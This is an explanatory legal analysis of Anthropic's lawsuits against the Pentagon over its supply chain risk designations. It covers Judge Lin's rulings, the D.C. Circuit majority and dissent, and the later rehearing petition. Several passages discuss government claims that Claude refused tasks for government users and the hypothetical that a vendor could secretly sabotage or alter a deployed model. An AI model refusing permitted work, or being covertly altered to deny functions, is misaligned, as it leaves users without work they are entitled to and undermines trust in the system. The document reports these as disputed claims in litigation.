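Judge Rita Lin held a first conference the next day, heard argument on 24 March and ruled on 26 March. By then Microsoft, retired senior military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, the Cato Institute and a group of Catholic moral theologians had filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

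Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends a government action while the lawsuit goes on. She found that Anthropic would probably win on its free speech and due process claims. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, and that the measures looked like "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". According to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026), she found nothing in the statute to support "the Orwellian notion" that officials could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way.

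The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's directive and the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 designation. It did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Lin required Anthropic to post a bond of only $100, which would compensate the government if the injunction proved wrongful. She paused the order for seven days so that the government could seek an emergency stay from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The government appealed on the seventh day, as Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported, but never asked for the emergency stay.

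Michael called the ruling "a disgrace" on X and said it contained "dozens of factual errors", according to Bloomberg Government. The government had a chance to correct any errors that summer, when both sides asked Lin to decide the case without a trial, but it did not respond to Anthropic's account of how Claude works on military systems.

Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, kept a live diary of the hearing on 30 July. Lin gave her 59-page judgment in the Northern District of California on 27 August, and the quotations below come from it unless another source is named. Summary judgment is available only where a reasonable jury could not find for the other side, so the facts that the government left uncontested mattered a lot. Lin described the government's file, whose whole rationale was Michael's memorandum, as "slim".

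### Is refusing a contract term speech?

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in activity the First Amendment protects, that the government's response was severe enough to "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the protected activity was a substantial motive for the response. Even then, the government could win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

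The government answered that the case did not involve speech. It argued that Anthropic had turned down a contract clause, and that a customer who walks away over the terms has not censored anyone. It also argued that Anthropic could not turn a commercial disagreement into protected speech by airing it in public. This argument has some merit, because if publicity were enough, any contractor in a price dispute could protect itself by going to the press.

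Lin considered what Anthropic had said about the clause, and did not hold that the refusal itself was speech. Anthropic's statements included its practical and moral reasons for keeping the two restrictions, which Amodei had explained to Hegseth in person and then to the public. Lin relied on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Janus* (2018), the justices held that a public-sector union's bargaining over pay and benefits can involve matters of great public concern, even though it is a contract negotiation. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), they refused to treat official pressure on a group's business relationships as unrelated to expression. Lin wrote that Anthropic was likewise discussing the limits on the government's use of advanced AI, not merely a "single contract".

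The government did not dispute the chilling effect. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told the court that the measures discouraged professional debate about the dangers of AI. Contractors' trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process".

### The posts as evidence of motive

Plaintiffs in retaliation cases often have to infer the motive from timing, because officials rarely announce it. Anthropic could point to both the timing and the officials' own words. Both posts came the day after Amodei's public refusal, and Hegseth's attacked the way Anthropic talked as well as its refusal, with phrases such as "sanctimonious rhetoric", "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology".

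Trump and Hegseth had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this as a complaint about public pressure, because Anthropic's private emails had been respectful and it had offered to help a new supplier take over. That reading is open to challenge, because Trump went on to object to the contract itself, complaining that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth's post also demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose. But Anthropic only had to show that its speech was a substantial motive, not the only one.

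Hegseth had also announced the designation on social media before anyone began the formal process of making the findings the statute requires. Lin thought this made "little sense except as an attempt to swiftly make a public example" of the company.

Michael's memorandum is stronger evidence than either post, which can be dismissed as bluster, because it sets out the official legal grounds for the designation and includes Anthropic's publicity among them. Michael wrote that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and cited its chief executive's public statements as a reason to distrust it.

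### Would the Pentagon have done it anyway?

The government argued that the publicity had made no difference. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and officials acted only when it refused the clause. Even if the company had refused privately, they said, the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk".

At this stage the government had to show that it *would* have taken the same steps anyway, not just that it could have. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had worked under the two restrictions for two years while receiving security clearances and praise. The record showed no one raising a supply chain concern until the press reported the dispute. To show that trust had broken down earlier, the government cited one line from Michael's emails, but in that line he was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

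Lin also relied on a recent filing in which the government said that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this to mean that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing, so its refusal to sign could not explain them. This is one of her less convincing points, because on 24 February Hegseth had told Anthropic that it *could* avoid designation by signing. His ultimatum is probably the best evidence the government had, since it tied the threat to the clause and came two days before Amodei's public refusal. Lin answered that the threat came only after the dispute had become public.

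The government also argued that it would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's statement if it had been angry about speech. Lin thought the continued negotiations helped Anthropic. Michael was still exchanging drafts by email on 4 March, days after his superiors had announced the punishment, which suggested that they did not find Anthropic's contract position intolerable. She thought the Pentagon might well have quietly signed a deal once it had made an example of the company.

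### The looser test for government contractors

The government has more power to restrict the speech of its employees and contractors than the speech of the general public. Under a test named after *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), judges weigh the speaker's interest against the government's interest in running its operations well. If that test applied, the Pentagon's loss of trust in a supplier could weigh heavily in the government's favor.

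Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply. Any customer can cancel a contract or decline to award one, but only a government can order every military supplier to cut off a company. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that *Pickering* does not cover steps outside a contractual relationship and that Lin should look at the challenged measures as a whole. The second concession may have hurt the government's case, because the formal letter covered only national security systems and, taken alone, looks much more like a purchasing decision than Hegseth's post does.

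Lin applied *Pickering* anyway, in case a higher court disagreed with her, and reached the same result. The government said it had lost trust in Anthropic because of the company's questions about military use, its usage restrictions, the refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the executive's remark about an operation. It argued that national security outweighed any chilling effect. Lin replied that the measures went far beyond addressing the risk of Anthropic secretly tampering with Claude. Trump's ban covered agencies with no national security role, and officials had kept seeking Anthropic's help in sensitive areas.

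The most difficult precedent for Anthropic was *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, decided earlier in 2026. The Ninth Circuit found in that case that an executive order had a legitimate national security basis, and that stray hostile remarks in accompanying talking points did not prove retaliation. Lin distinguished the case because Trump and Hegseth had put the hostile language into the orders themselves.

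Lin was also troubled by an exchange at the hearing. She had asked whether the government would violate the First Amendment by ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and its lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no answer. She wrote that the law had already settled the question.

### No notice and no hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking liberty or property without fair procedure. Nobody has a right to be awarded a government contract, so Anthropic needed to identify something else it had lost. It relied on a doctrine called "stigma-plus", under which damage by the government to a person's reputation counts as a loss of liberty if the person also loses a legal right. In a 1971 case, the Supreme Court applied this idea to a law that let officials publicly name people as excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them liquor.

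Lin found both elements, because officials had labelled Anthropic an adversary of the United States and taken away its right to compete for federal work on equal terms. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had recognised a similar loss in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.

The government replied that some agencies had not yet complied when the injunction came. Lin answered that she was judging the officials' orders, not how quickly each agency complied.

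To decide how much procedure Anthropic was entitled to, Lin weighed the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's reasons for acting. The risk was serious, because the Pentagon had made a mistake about Anthropic's access to deployed models. Anthropic could have corrected it beforehand if officials had disclosed their reasons.

The government said that Anthropic had enough recourse because it could ask the Pentagon to reconsider within thirty days or go to court. Officials can sometimes act first and hear objections later, for example when they may need to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Lin saw no comparable urgency here, since the Pentagon decided when to install a new version of Claude and could have heard from Anthropic first. Secrecy was no obstacle either, because the government had filed its entire record on the court's public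 docket.

Lin left Section 3252 in force and accepted that the Secretary can often use it without warning, for example against an urgent danger or a foreign company. But in her view, an American company with a large federal business should ordinarily get notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing before the government names it a security risk.

### The ban on dealing with Anthropic

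Hegseth's order barring military contractors and suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic was the easiest measure to strike down, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. The remaining question was whether a court could review an order posted on X. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can generally review only a "final" agency action, meaning one that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences.

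The government asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he had no power to order it. She refused because this would shield an order from review whenever the official who gave it had exceeded his authority. She noted that Hegseth wrote the post as head of the department, made it effective immediately and called it final. The Pentagon could also have enforced it without citing it, by giving no new work to contractors that kept dealing with Anthropic.

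The government could also have easily cleared up the confusion by agreeing to an injunction against this part of the post, but its lawyers refused at the March hearing, saying the Pentagon "will take action as needed". Hegseth had still not withdrawn that part of the post by late August.

Lin found it a "close call" whether the rest of the post, in which Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic, was itself a final action. She did not have to decide, because she found the designation unlawful even if the post and the later paperwork counted as a single decision.

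### Trust and the meaning of "supply chain risk"

Lin rejected Michael's argument that Anthropic's contract terms alone met the definition in Section 3252. She wrote that the definition concerns "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She found support in the 2010 Senate report, which described a fear of counterfeit parts and malicious code.

The government's lawyers made a better argument than Michael had. They said that a supplier's hostility is evidence of what it might do if it does not get its way, and that judges should be at their "most deferential" because predicting this is part of the Pentagon's expertise. The argument is serious because officials responsible for soldiers' lives cannot always wait for proof that a supplier means harm, and a judge is poorly placed to tell them whom to trust.

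Lin was willing to defer, but she asked what the prediction of sabotage was based on. The government had conceded that the technology was no riskier than other models, so Anthropic stood out only because it had asked questions and defended its position in public. The government had not explained its "inferential leap" from that conduct to sabotage. Lin wrote that the statute's limits on the Secretary would be meaningless if he could designate any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

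The judge's ruling depends on the lack of any concrete reason to suspect that this American company would secretly sabotage its product. She did not rule that an American company could never be an adversary, and an intercepted message about planting a backdoor would presumably have changed the result.

In response to the worry that Claude could return through a subcontractor, Lin cited a procurement rule that bars contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to companies the government has debarred, suspended or proposed for debarment. The rule is an imperfect substitute because it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include some versions of Claude, and because the Pentagon would have had to start debarment or suspension proceedings against Anthropic or get it to accept exclusion voluntarily. Her more persuasive point was that nothing in the file explained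 why ordinary measures like this would not be enough.

### Missing steps and a rushed file

Section 3252 provides no hearing, so its internal checks matter more. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the file contained no sign that anyone had considered any. He sent six congressional committees identical notices that omitted the discussion of alternatives the statute requires.

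The risk assessment also came from Michael, although the Pentagon's own rules required it to come from the intelligence chief. Michael explained that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule.

The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision and Congress had not asked for more information. A court can excuse an error as harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the procedure or the outcome. Lin thought that Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more, and that no one could tell what a properly informed Congress would have done. Lin also used the argument about Hegseth's commitment against the government, quoting its statement that there was "no doubt" about that commitment as evidence that his February post was a final decision.

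She then found the designation arbitrary because the Pentagon had skipped an issue that Congress told it to consider, and because the evidence contradicted its main reason. She also inferred that the reasons were a pretext that officials had come up with to justify a decision they had already made. She relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the first Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census.

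The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court accepted that an agency could reconsider a policy after its leaders had shown what outcome they wanted. But the agency in that case had taken six weeks, while Hegseth signed the designation four days after his post.

All but one of the documents supporting the designation dated from 2 or 3 March or came from the litigation. The exception was a background report by an outside vendor, dated 26 February, two days after the ultimatum. The report contained no evidence of the risks that Michael later described.

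Judges normally review an agency's decision using only the agency's file. Lin made an exception for Michael's email saying that a deal was "very close", because a court can look outside the file for evidence of bad faith. She added that she would have reached the same conclusion without it, so excluding the email on appeal would not by itself overturn her finding.

### The claims Anthropic lost

Lin divided the eighteen defendants into three groups. She found that the Pentagon and eight other bodies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, had issued final orders to stop using Claude. They called this "internal IT housekeeping", but she held that it was an unauthorised sanction, because one agency after another had said it was following the President's directive.

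The Departments of Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, NASA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission won on the sanctions claim but lost on the speech and due process claims. They had begun to comply with the directive, but the record did not show that they had reached a final decision. The other four, the Federal Reserve Board, the Social Security Administration, the National Endowment for the Arts and the Executive Office of the President, won on every claim. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against them.

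Anthropic's most significant loss was its separation of powers claim. The company argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the President the power to order every agency to stop using its technology. Lin found that Anthropic had cited a few procurement statutes "in passing" without showing that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She held only that this directive was retaliatory and came without due process. A future president who told agencies to drop a supplier for another reason could probably cite this part of her ruling in defence.

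### What the judgment ordered

Lin declared the measures unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. She also cancelled the Section 3252 designation, the ban on contractors' dealings and the other agencies' orders, and returned the designation to the Pentagon.

The government had asked Lin to send the designation back for reconsideration but leave it in force meanwhile, as the D.C. Circuit had done in Hesai's case. She refused because Hesai had shown only procedural errors, whereas Anthropic had shown that the designation violated the substance of the statute. The government also argued that an injunction would be redundant if she cancelled the measures. She disagreed because cancelling the designation would not stop agencies from returning to Trump's directive.

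The judge also denied a request to pause the new injunction for seven days. The government had complied with the March order for more than five months, which she said gave it ample time to identify any harm the order caused. After the ruling, Anthropic said it remained focused on "working productively with the government", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

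The Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from Anthropic's competitors. Lin had ruled only on Section 3252, and the Section 4713 designation remained in force, so Michael may not have been defying her when he wrote in early September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. A contractor that took her judgment as permission to use Claude on Pentagon work might have been wrong and lost money as a result.

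### Criticism and the appeals

After the March injunction, Fox News reported a debate over whether Lin was pushing the courts into national security decisions. That criticism has little force against her ruling on the contractor ban, which the government did not try to justify, and more against her rejection of the Pentagon's prediction about what Anthropic might do. Even there, she relied on the record the government had compiled, and the government had dropped the most alarming claim in it.

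The D.C. Circuit's September decision is a more serious challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court held that Hegseth had acted reasonably in making the Section 4713 designation and had not violated Anthropic's speech or due process rights. One judge dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow that decision, but the two cases share most of their facts.

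In April the government appealed the preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit. On 22 April it asked that court to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, because the two cases overlapped and the D.C. case was moving faster. The Ninth Circuit agreed, and Lin let her own case continue in the meantime, as Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026) reported. The government must file a motion on what should happen next within 21 days of the end of the D.C. Circuit case. That period had apparently not begun by November, because on 13 October Anthropic had asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing.

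Lin's August judgment has since replaced the preliminary injunction, so the government would ordinarily need to file a new appeal to challenge it. Axios expected it to do so. The government usually has 60 days to appeal such a judgment, so the deadline would have been about 26 October. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, dated 19 October, mentions only the April appeal.

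## The appeals court ruling for the Pentagon

### The April refusal to suspend the designation

While Lin was hearing the California case, the D.C. Circuit was considering Anthropic's challenge to the Section 4713 designation. On 11 March 2026 the company asked for a stay, which would suspend the designation during the case, or failing that, a fast decision. On 8 April, thirteen days after Lin suspended the companion designation, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused the stay but agreed to expedite the case.

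A court considering a stay weighs whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will meanwhile suffer harm that no later ruling could repair, and how a stay would affect the other side and the public. Lin had found that Anthropic would probably win, but the D.C. Circuit judges did not decide that question and weighed only the harms. In the unsigned statement attached to their order, they called the legal issues "novel and difficult" and wrote that they had found little precedent.

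The judges treated Anthropic's harm as mostly financial. The company had argued that being denied a hearing and suffering retaliation for its speech were constitutional injuries. The judges said that a hearing was useful to Anthropic only as a way to keep profitable contracts, and that the company had not shown that the dispute had chilled its speech during the lawsuit. They accepted that Anthropic might lose significant sums and could not recover them from the government even if it won. But they questioned how large the losses would be, because Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. They also cited signs that the dispute had helped Anthropic's business, including Amodei's remark to staff that Claude was second in the app store.

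The judges weighed the harm to Anthropic against the needs of a military in the middle of an armed conflict. They wrote that a stay would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services". They described Anthropic's side as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

Parts of this reasoning are open to question. With the designation suspended, the Pentagon could still have dropped Claude by ordinary means, as Lin's injunction allowed. It would mainly have lost its power to keep Claude out of its contractors' work. It had also given itself up to 180 days to stop using the product. The judges cited Amodei "publicly" calling the Pentagon's statements "just straight up lies" as a sign of how far relations had broken down, but those words appear to come from his message to staff, which reached the public through a news report.

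The judges asked both sides to brief three questions: whether the law allowed the court to hear the case yet, whether the Pentagon had taken any of the procurement actions listed in Section 4713, and whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The September ruling depended largely on the answer to the third question.

### Sixteen outside briefs and a divided bench

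The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs, which come from people and groups outside the lawsuit, for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former defence secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, a taxpayers' group and the Catholic moral theologians who had also backed it in California. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed in their personal capacities, although their employers were competing for the work Anthropic stood to lose. TechNet (2026), a technology trade association, filed jointly with three others, including CCIA.

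Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute wrote the only brief supporting the government. The imbalance has no legal weight, but it suggests that many companies and former officials saw a risk to others besides Anthropic.

The judges heard arguments on 19 May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks would apply equally to the models the Pentagon was testing as replacements. Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

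Two days later the judges asked for more written argument. On 3 June Hegseth considered Anthropic's objections to the designation and left it in place. Anthropic then had a second petition before the court, apparently challenging that decision, and the judges joined the two cases on 24 June, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Hegseth's decision helped the government, which could now reply that it had heard Anthropic's objections.

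### How the majority read "manipulate"

On 25 September the court denied both petitions by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Much of the case depended on a few words in Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function.

Anthropic argued that Congress had aimed these words at hostile states and other bad actors, and that they did not cover an American company without ties to foreign adversaries. Katsas disagreed. According to CCIA, he took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". A person can do either openly and with good intentions, so the majority held that the government did not have to prove a bad motive or secrecy.

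He then applied the definition to how Anthropic builds Claude. The company trains Claude to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and trains it on a written constitution, a set of principles meant to give the model stable values and character. Most people would call these safety features, but under the majority's reading they are also manipulation, because they control what the product will do and each refusal denies the user a function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog's summary of the ruling, quotes Katsas as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

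Katsas was not persuaded by an argument that had helped Anthropic in California. The company had said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" that would let it interfere with a model already in service. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". To keep its models up to date, the military has to keep accepting new ones from the supplier. Testing a new version could show the Pentagon what Claude refuses to do, but it would not remove those refusals.

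The majority found "ample support" in the record for Hegseth's conclusion. Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. This dispute was behind the claim in Michael's memorandum that an Anthropic executive had questioned such a use. Press reports that Anthropic itself put into the record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Michael wrote that it raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working.

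This is fairly weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat. The refusals that the government cited in California came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, used at a public health agency, and Michael did not say that Anthropic had tried to stop the January operation. But the majority did not require strong evidence. The statute covers a "risk", the government did not have to show hostility, and the judges held that they owed the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved "assessments of national security".

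Section 4713 also requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. One such measure might have been to keep Claude out of weapons planning while letting contractors use it for paperwork. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor. That description of the burden is reasonable, but accepting it makes the requirement easy to satisfy for any product with many uses, including nearly all general-purpose AI models.

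The definition now excludes very few AI companies. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading they all "manipulate" their products and could "deny" a function to a military user. A defender of the ruling could argue that Congress set the main limits by requiring findings that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But those findings are judgments about national security, where the majority thought courts should defer most.

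### Missing notice and the constitutional claims

Hegseth had skipped the usual advance notice by invoking an "urgent national security interest". Anthropic argued that he had no real emergency.

The majority held that any error over the missing notice was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic a further notice with its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had rejected the response on 3 June. Katsas wrote that the company, having "already mounted a failed challenge", could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The court could therefore resolve the notice issue without deciding whether the emergency was genuine.

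An agency could exploit this reasoning by excluding a company first and hearing its objections later. By the time judges reached the case, the later hearing would usually have cured the lack of an earlier one, but the company would already have lost its contracts. In this case, the person who heard the objections had announced in February that his decision was final.

Urgency mattered more to the due process claim. The majority held that the Constitution allowed the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic after excluding it, instead of before, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly. It added that the Pentagon had promptly told the company its reasons. Anthropic noted in its brief that it received the notice on 4 March but did not see the determination until 19 March. Lin had found no such urgency on similar facts.

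The majority agreed with Anthropic on two of the three elements of its First Amendment claim: its advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, and its exclusion was a punishment serious enough to count as retaliation. But the majority found "no causal connection" between the speech and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage, which relies mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. Hegseth acted only in late February, after Anthropic had refused the "all lawful uses" clause.

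Katsas read Hegseth's post the same way. He acknowledged its "pungent" language but wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an executive action is lawful. In the post, Hegseth criticized how Anthropic did business, demanded access to its models for every lawful purpose and objected to a "veto power" over operations, all of which the majority viewed as complaints about a contract.

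The chronology is a good argument against the idea that officials punished Anthropic for its general views on AI. It is a weaker argument against the claim Anthropic made in California, that officials punished it for taking this dispute public. Amodei refused the clause publicly the day before Hegseth's post, so the timing is consistent with a reaction to either the refusal or the publicity. Lin had relied on Michael's complaints about the company's publicity and his email of 4 March, both of which count against the majority's account.

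### Henderson's dissent

Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed to the court in 1990, thought that Section 4713 did not cover Anthropic's conduct at all. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary has this backwards and reports her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition.)

Henderson started from the words around "manipulate". Congress listed it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and judges often use the specific words in a list to narrow a general word at the end. For example, a ban on "punching, kicking or otherwise touching" another player would not normally be read to cover a handshake. Henderson also looked at the legislative history, which the majority had found no need to follow, and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". On her reading, manipulation means "intentionally subversive acts,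 carried out through deceptive means", as CCIA quotes her.

Anthropic told the Pentagon in writing what Claude could not be used for, and the Pentagon accepted those terms for some time before it objected. Henderson wrote that Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She pointed out that, under the majority's definition, such a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product.

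She also wrote that the company that replaced Anthropic would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ...". A company negotiating with the Pentagon would have to weigh the loss of one contract against exclusion from all of the department's work.

Her reading also has difficulties. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb in a list that also includes "extract data", which a company might do for ordinary commercial reasons. Congress also wrote "any person" in Section 4713 a few months after putting a law about "an adversary" into the permanent code, which makes it harder to argue that it meant only adversaries.

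Henderson thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to address free speech. Because her dissent concerned only the definition, no judge on the panel disputed the majority's treatment of urgency, notice or retaliation.

### The petition to the full court

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by all the court's active judges (en banc). Appeals courts rarely agree to this, reserving it for cases that conflict with earlier rulings or raise questions "of exceptional importance", and Anthropic said its case did both. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out the company's four arguments.

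Anthropic's first objection, on the statute, was that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It then objected that Hegseth had invoked urgency "in a single conclusory sentence", and that treating the missing notice as harmless defeated the purpose of requiring it.

On due process, Anthropic argued that an American company now gets "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". The comparison has a basis in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001). In that case, the D.C. Circuit held that the State Department generally had to warn a foreign group with a presence in the United States, and hear from it, before designating it a terrorist organisation. The government could skip these steps if it showed a particular need. Anthropic says the Pentagon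 never showed such a need.

The free speech argument relied on Hegseth's words, including "defective altruism", a play on the name of the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about dangerous AI. Anthropic contrasted the panel's finding of no retaliatory motive with Lin's finding of "direct evidence" of one in the parallel designation.

Lawyers have also criticised the panel's method. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faulted the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. He accepted that hearings, committee reports and floor statements cannot settle a case alone, but noted that Supreme Court justices of different persuasions had recently been willing to look beyond the text.

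His criticism is strongest on "manipulate", which can suggest either skilful handling or trickery. A dictionary will list both senses, so the judge has to choose between them, and the law's purpose is an obvious guide. The criticism is less persuasive as a complete answer, because Congress often passes a law in response to one danger and writes it broadly enough to cover others. Here it chose "any person", even though many members may have associated the law with Kaspersky and Huawei.

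The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but they show that the full court has been willing to overrule its own panels on presidential power. If the court declines to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

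### What other suppliers are worried about

Many suppliers limit what customers may do with their products. A satellite company may forbid customers from using its service to guide weapons, and a software company may switch off an account that breaks its licence. Both control how their products operate and may refuse a use the customer wants. After September, a supplier with terms like these has to consider whether the Pentagon could call those terms a supply chain risk.

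CCIA argued that the ruling turned a protection against foreign cyber espionage into "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". Anthropic made a similar point in its petition, warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA supported Anthropic in court and speaks for companies that would like to keep control of their terms, so its alarm is to be expected. But Henderson, who has no such interest, raised much the same concern.

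The fear is probably overstated for routine licence terms. An official would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security, and even a deferential court might reject a designation over an unpaid bill. The fear is more realistic for companies that make products the military relies on but object to particular military uses. They cannot easily predict which objection would lead to a designation, so some may choose not to object.

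The main reply to these worries is Thayer's argument about operational uncertainty, which applies whether or not a supplier would ever commit sabotage. He made it on 28 August in response to the California judgment, while accepting Lin's point that officials cannot end judicial review just by saying "national security". Four weeks later, the appeals court majority gave similar reasoning.

He is right that a supplier can be unreliable without bad intentions. An officer planning an evacuation needs the software to work, whatever the company's reasons for refusing. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which nobody disputes it may do. But it justifies a designation only if the Pentagon also needs to keep the product out of what its contractors build. There is a fair case for that where Claude is part of a targeting system, but hardly any where a contractor uses it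 to format invoices.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The courts disagreed partly because they were interpreting different statutes, so both could be right about the meaning of supply chain risk. Lin read Section 3252 as covering secret sabotage by an adversary, while the D.C. Circuit read Section 4713 as requiring neither secrecy nor hostility. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition.

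The difference in wording also changed which facts mattered. In the California case, the government needed to show that Anthropic might secretly tamper with Claude, and it had little evidence for this. In the Washington case, the restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude were enough, so the company's best evidence, that it could not access a deployed model, no longer rebutted the government's case.

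The scope of each case had some influence on the split over free speech and due process. The statutes cannot explain that split, because the constitutional rules are the same under both. Besides the formal designation, Lin was judging the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which were both hard to explain as purchasing decisions. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Section 4713 exclusion, which was narrower and came with more paperwork.

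The judges also asked different questions about motive. Lin required the government to prove that it would have taken the same measures without Anthropic's speech. The D.C. Circuit majority never reached that question because it found that Anthropic had not shown that its speech caused the exclusion. On due process, the D.C. Circuit could also cite the June reconsideration as a hearing.

Under similar standards of review, both courts could set aside a designation that was arbitrary or lacked support in the record, but they differed greatly in how much they trusted the government. Lin was willing to defer to a prediction about sabotage if the government explained how it had reached it. In the Northern District of California's judgment, she called the government's file "slim", while the majority in Washington thought much the same account gave Hegseth "ample support". The wording of the two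 statutes seems unlikely to explain all of that difference. The judges disagreed about how far a court should test an official's reasons once he has invoked national security.

### What is in force now

As of late November 2026, the Section 4713 designation remains in force against Anthropic. The rehearing petition does not suspend it, and a decision to rehear the case would not automatically lift it, because the court never stayed the designation. Lin's judgment against the Section 3252 designation and the two social media orders also stands, as the case history shows no pause through 19 October, unless a higher court has paused it since.

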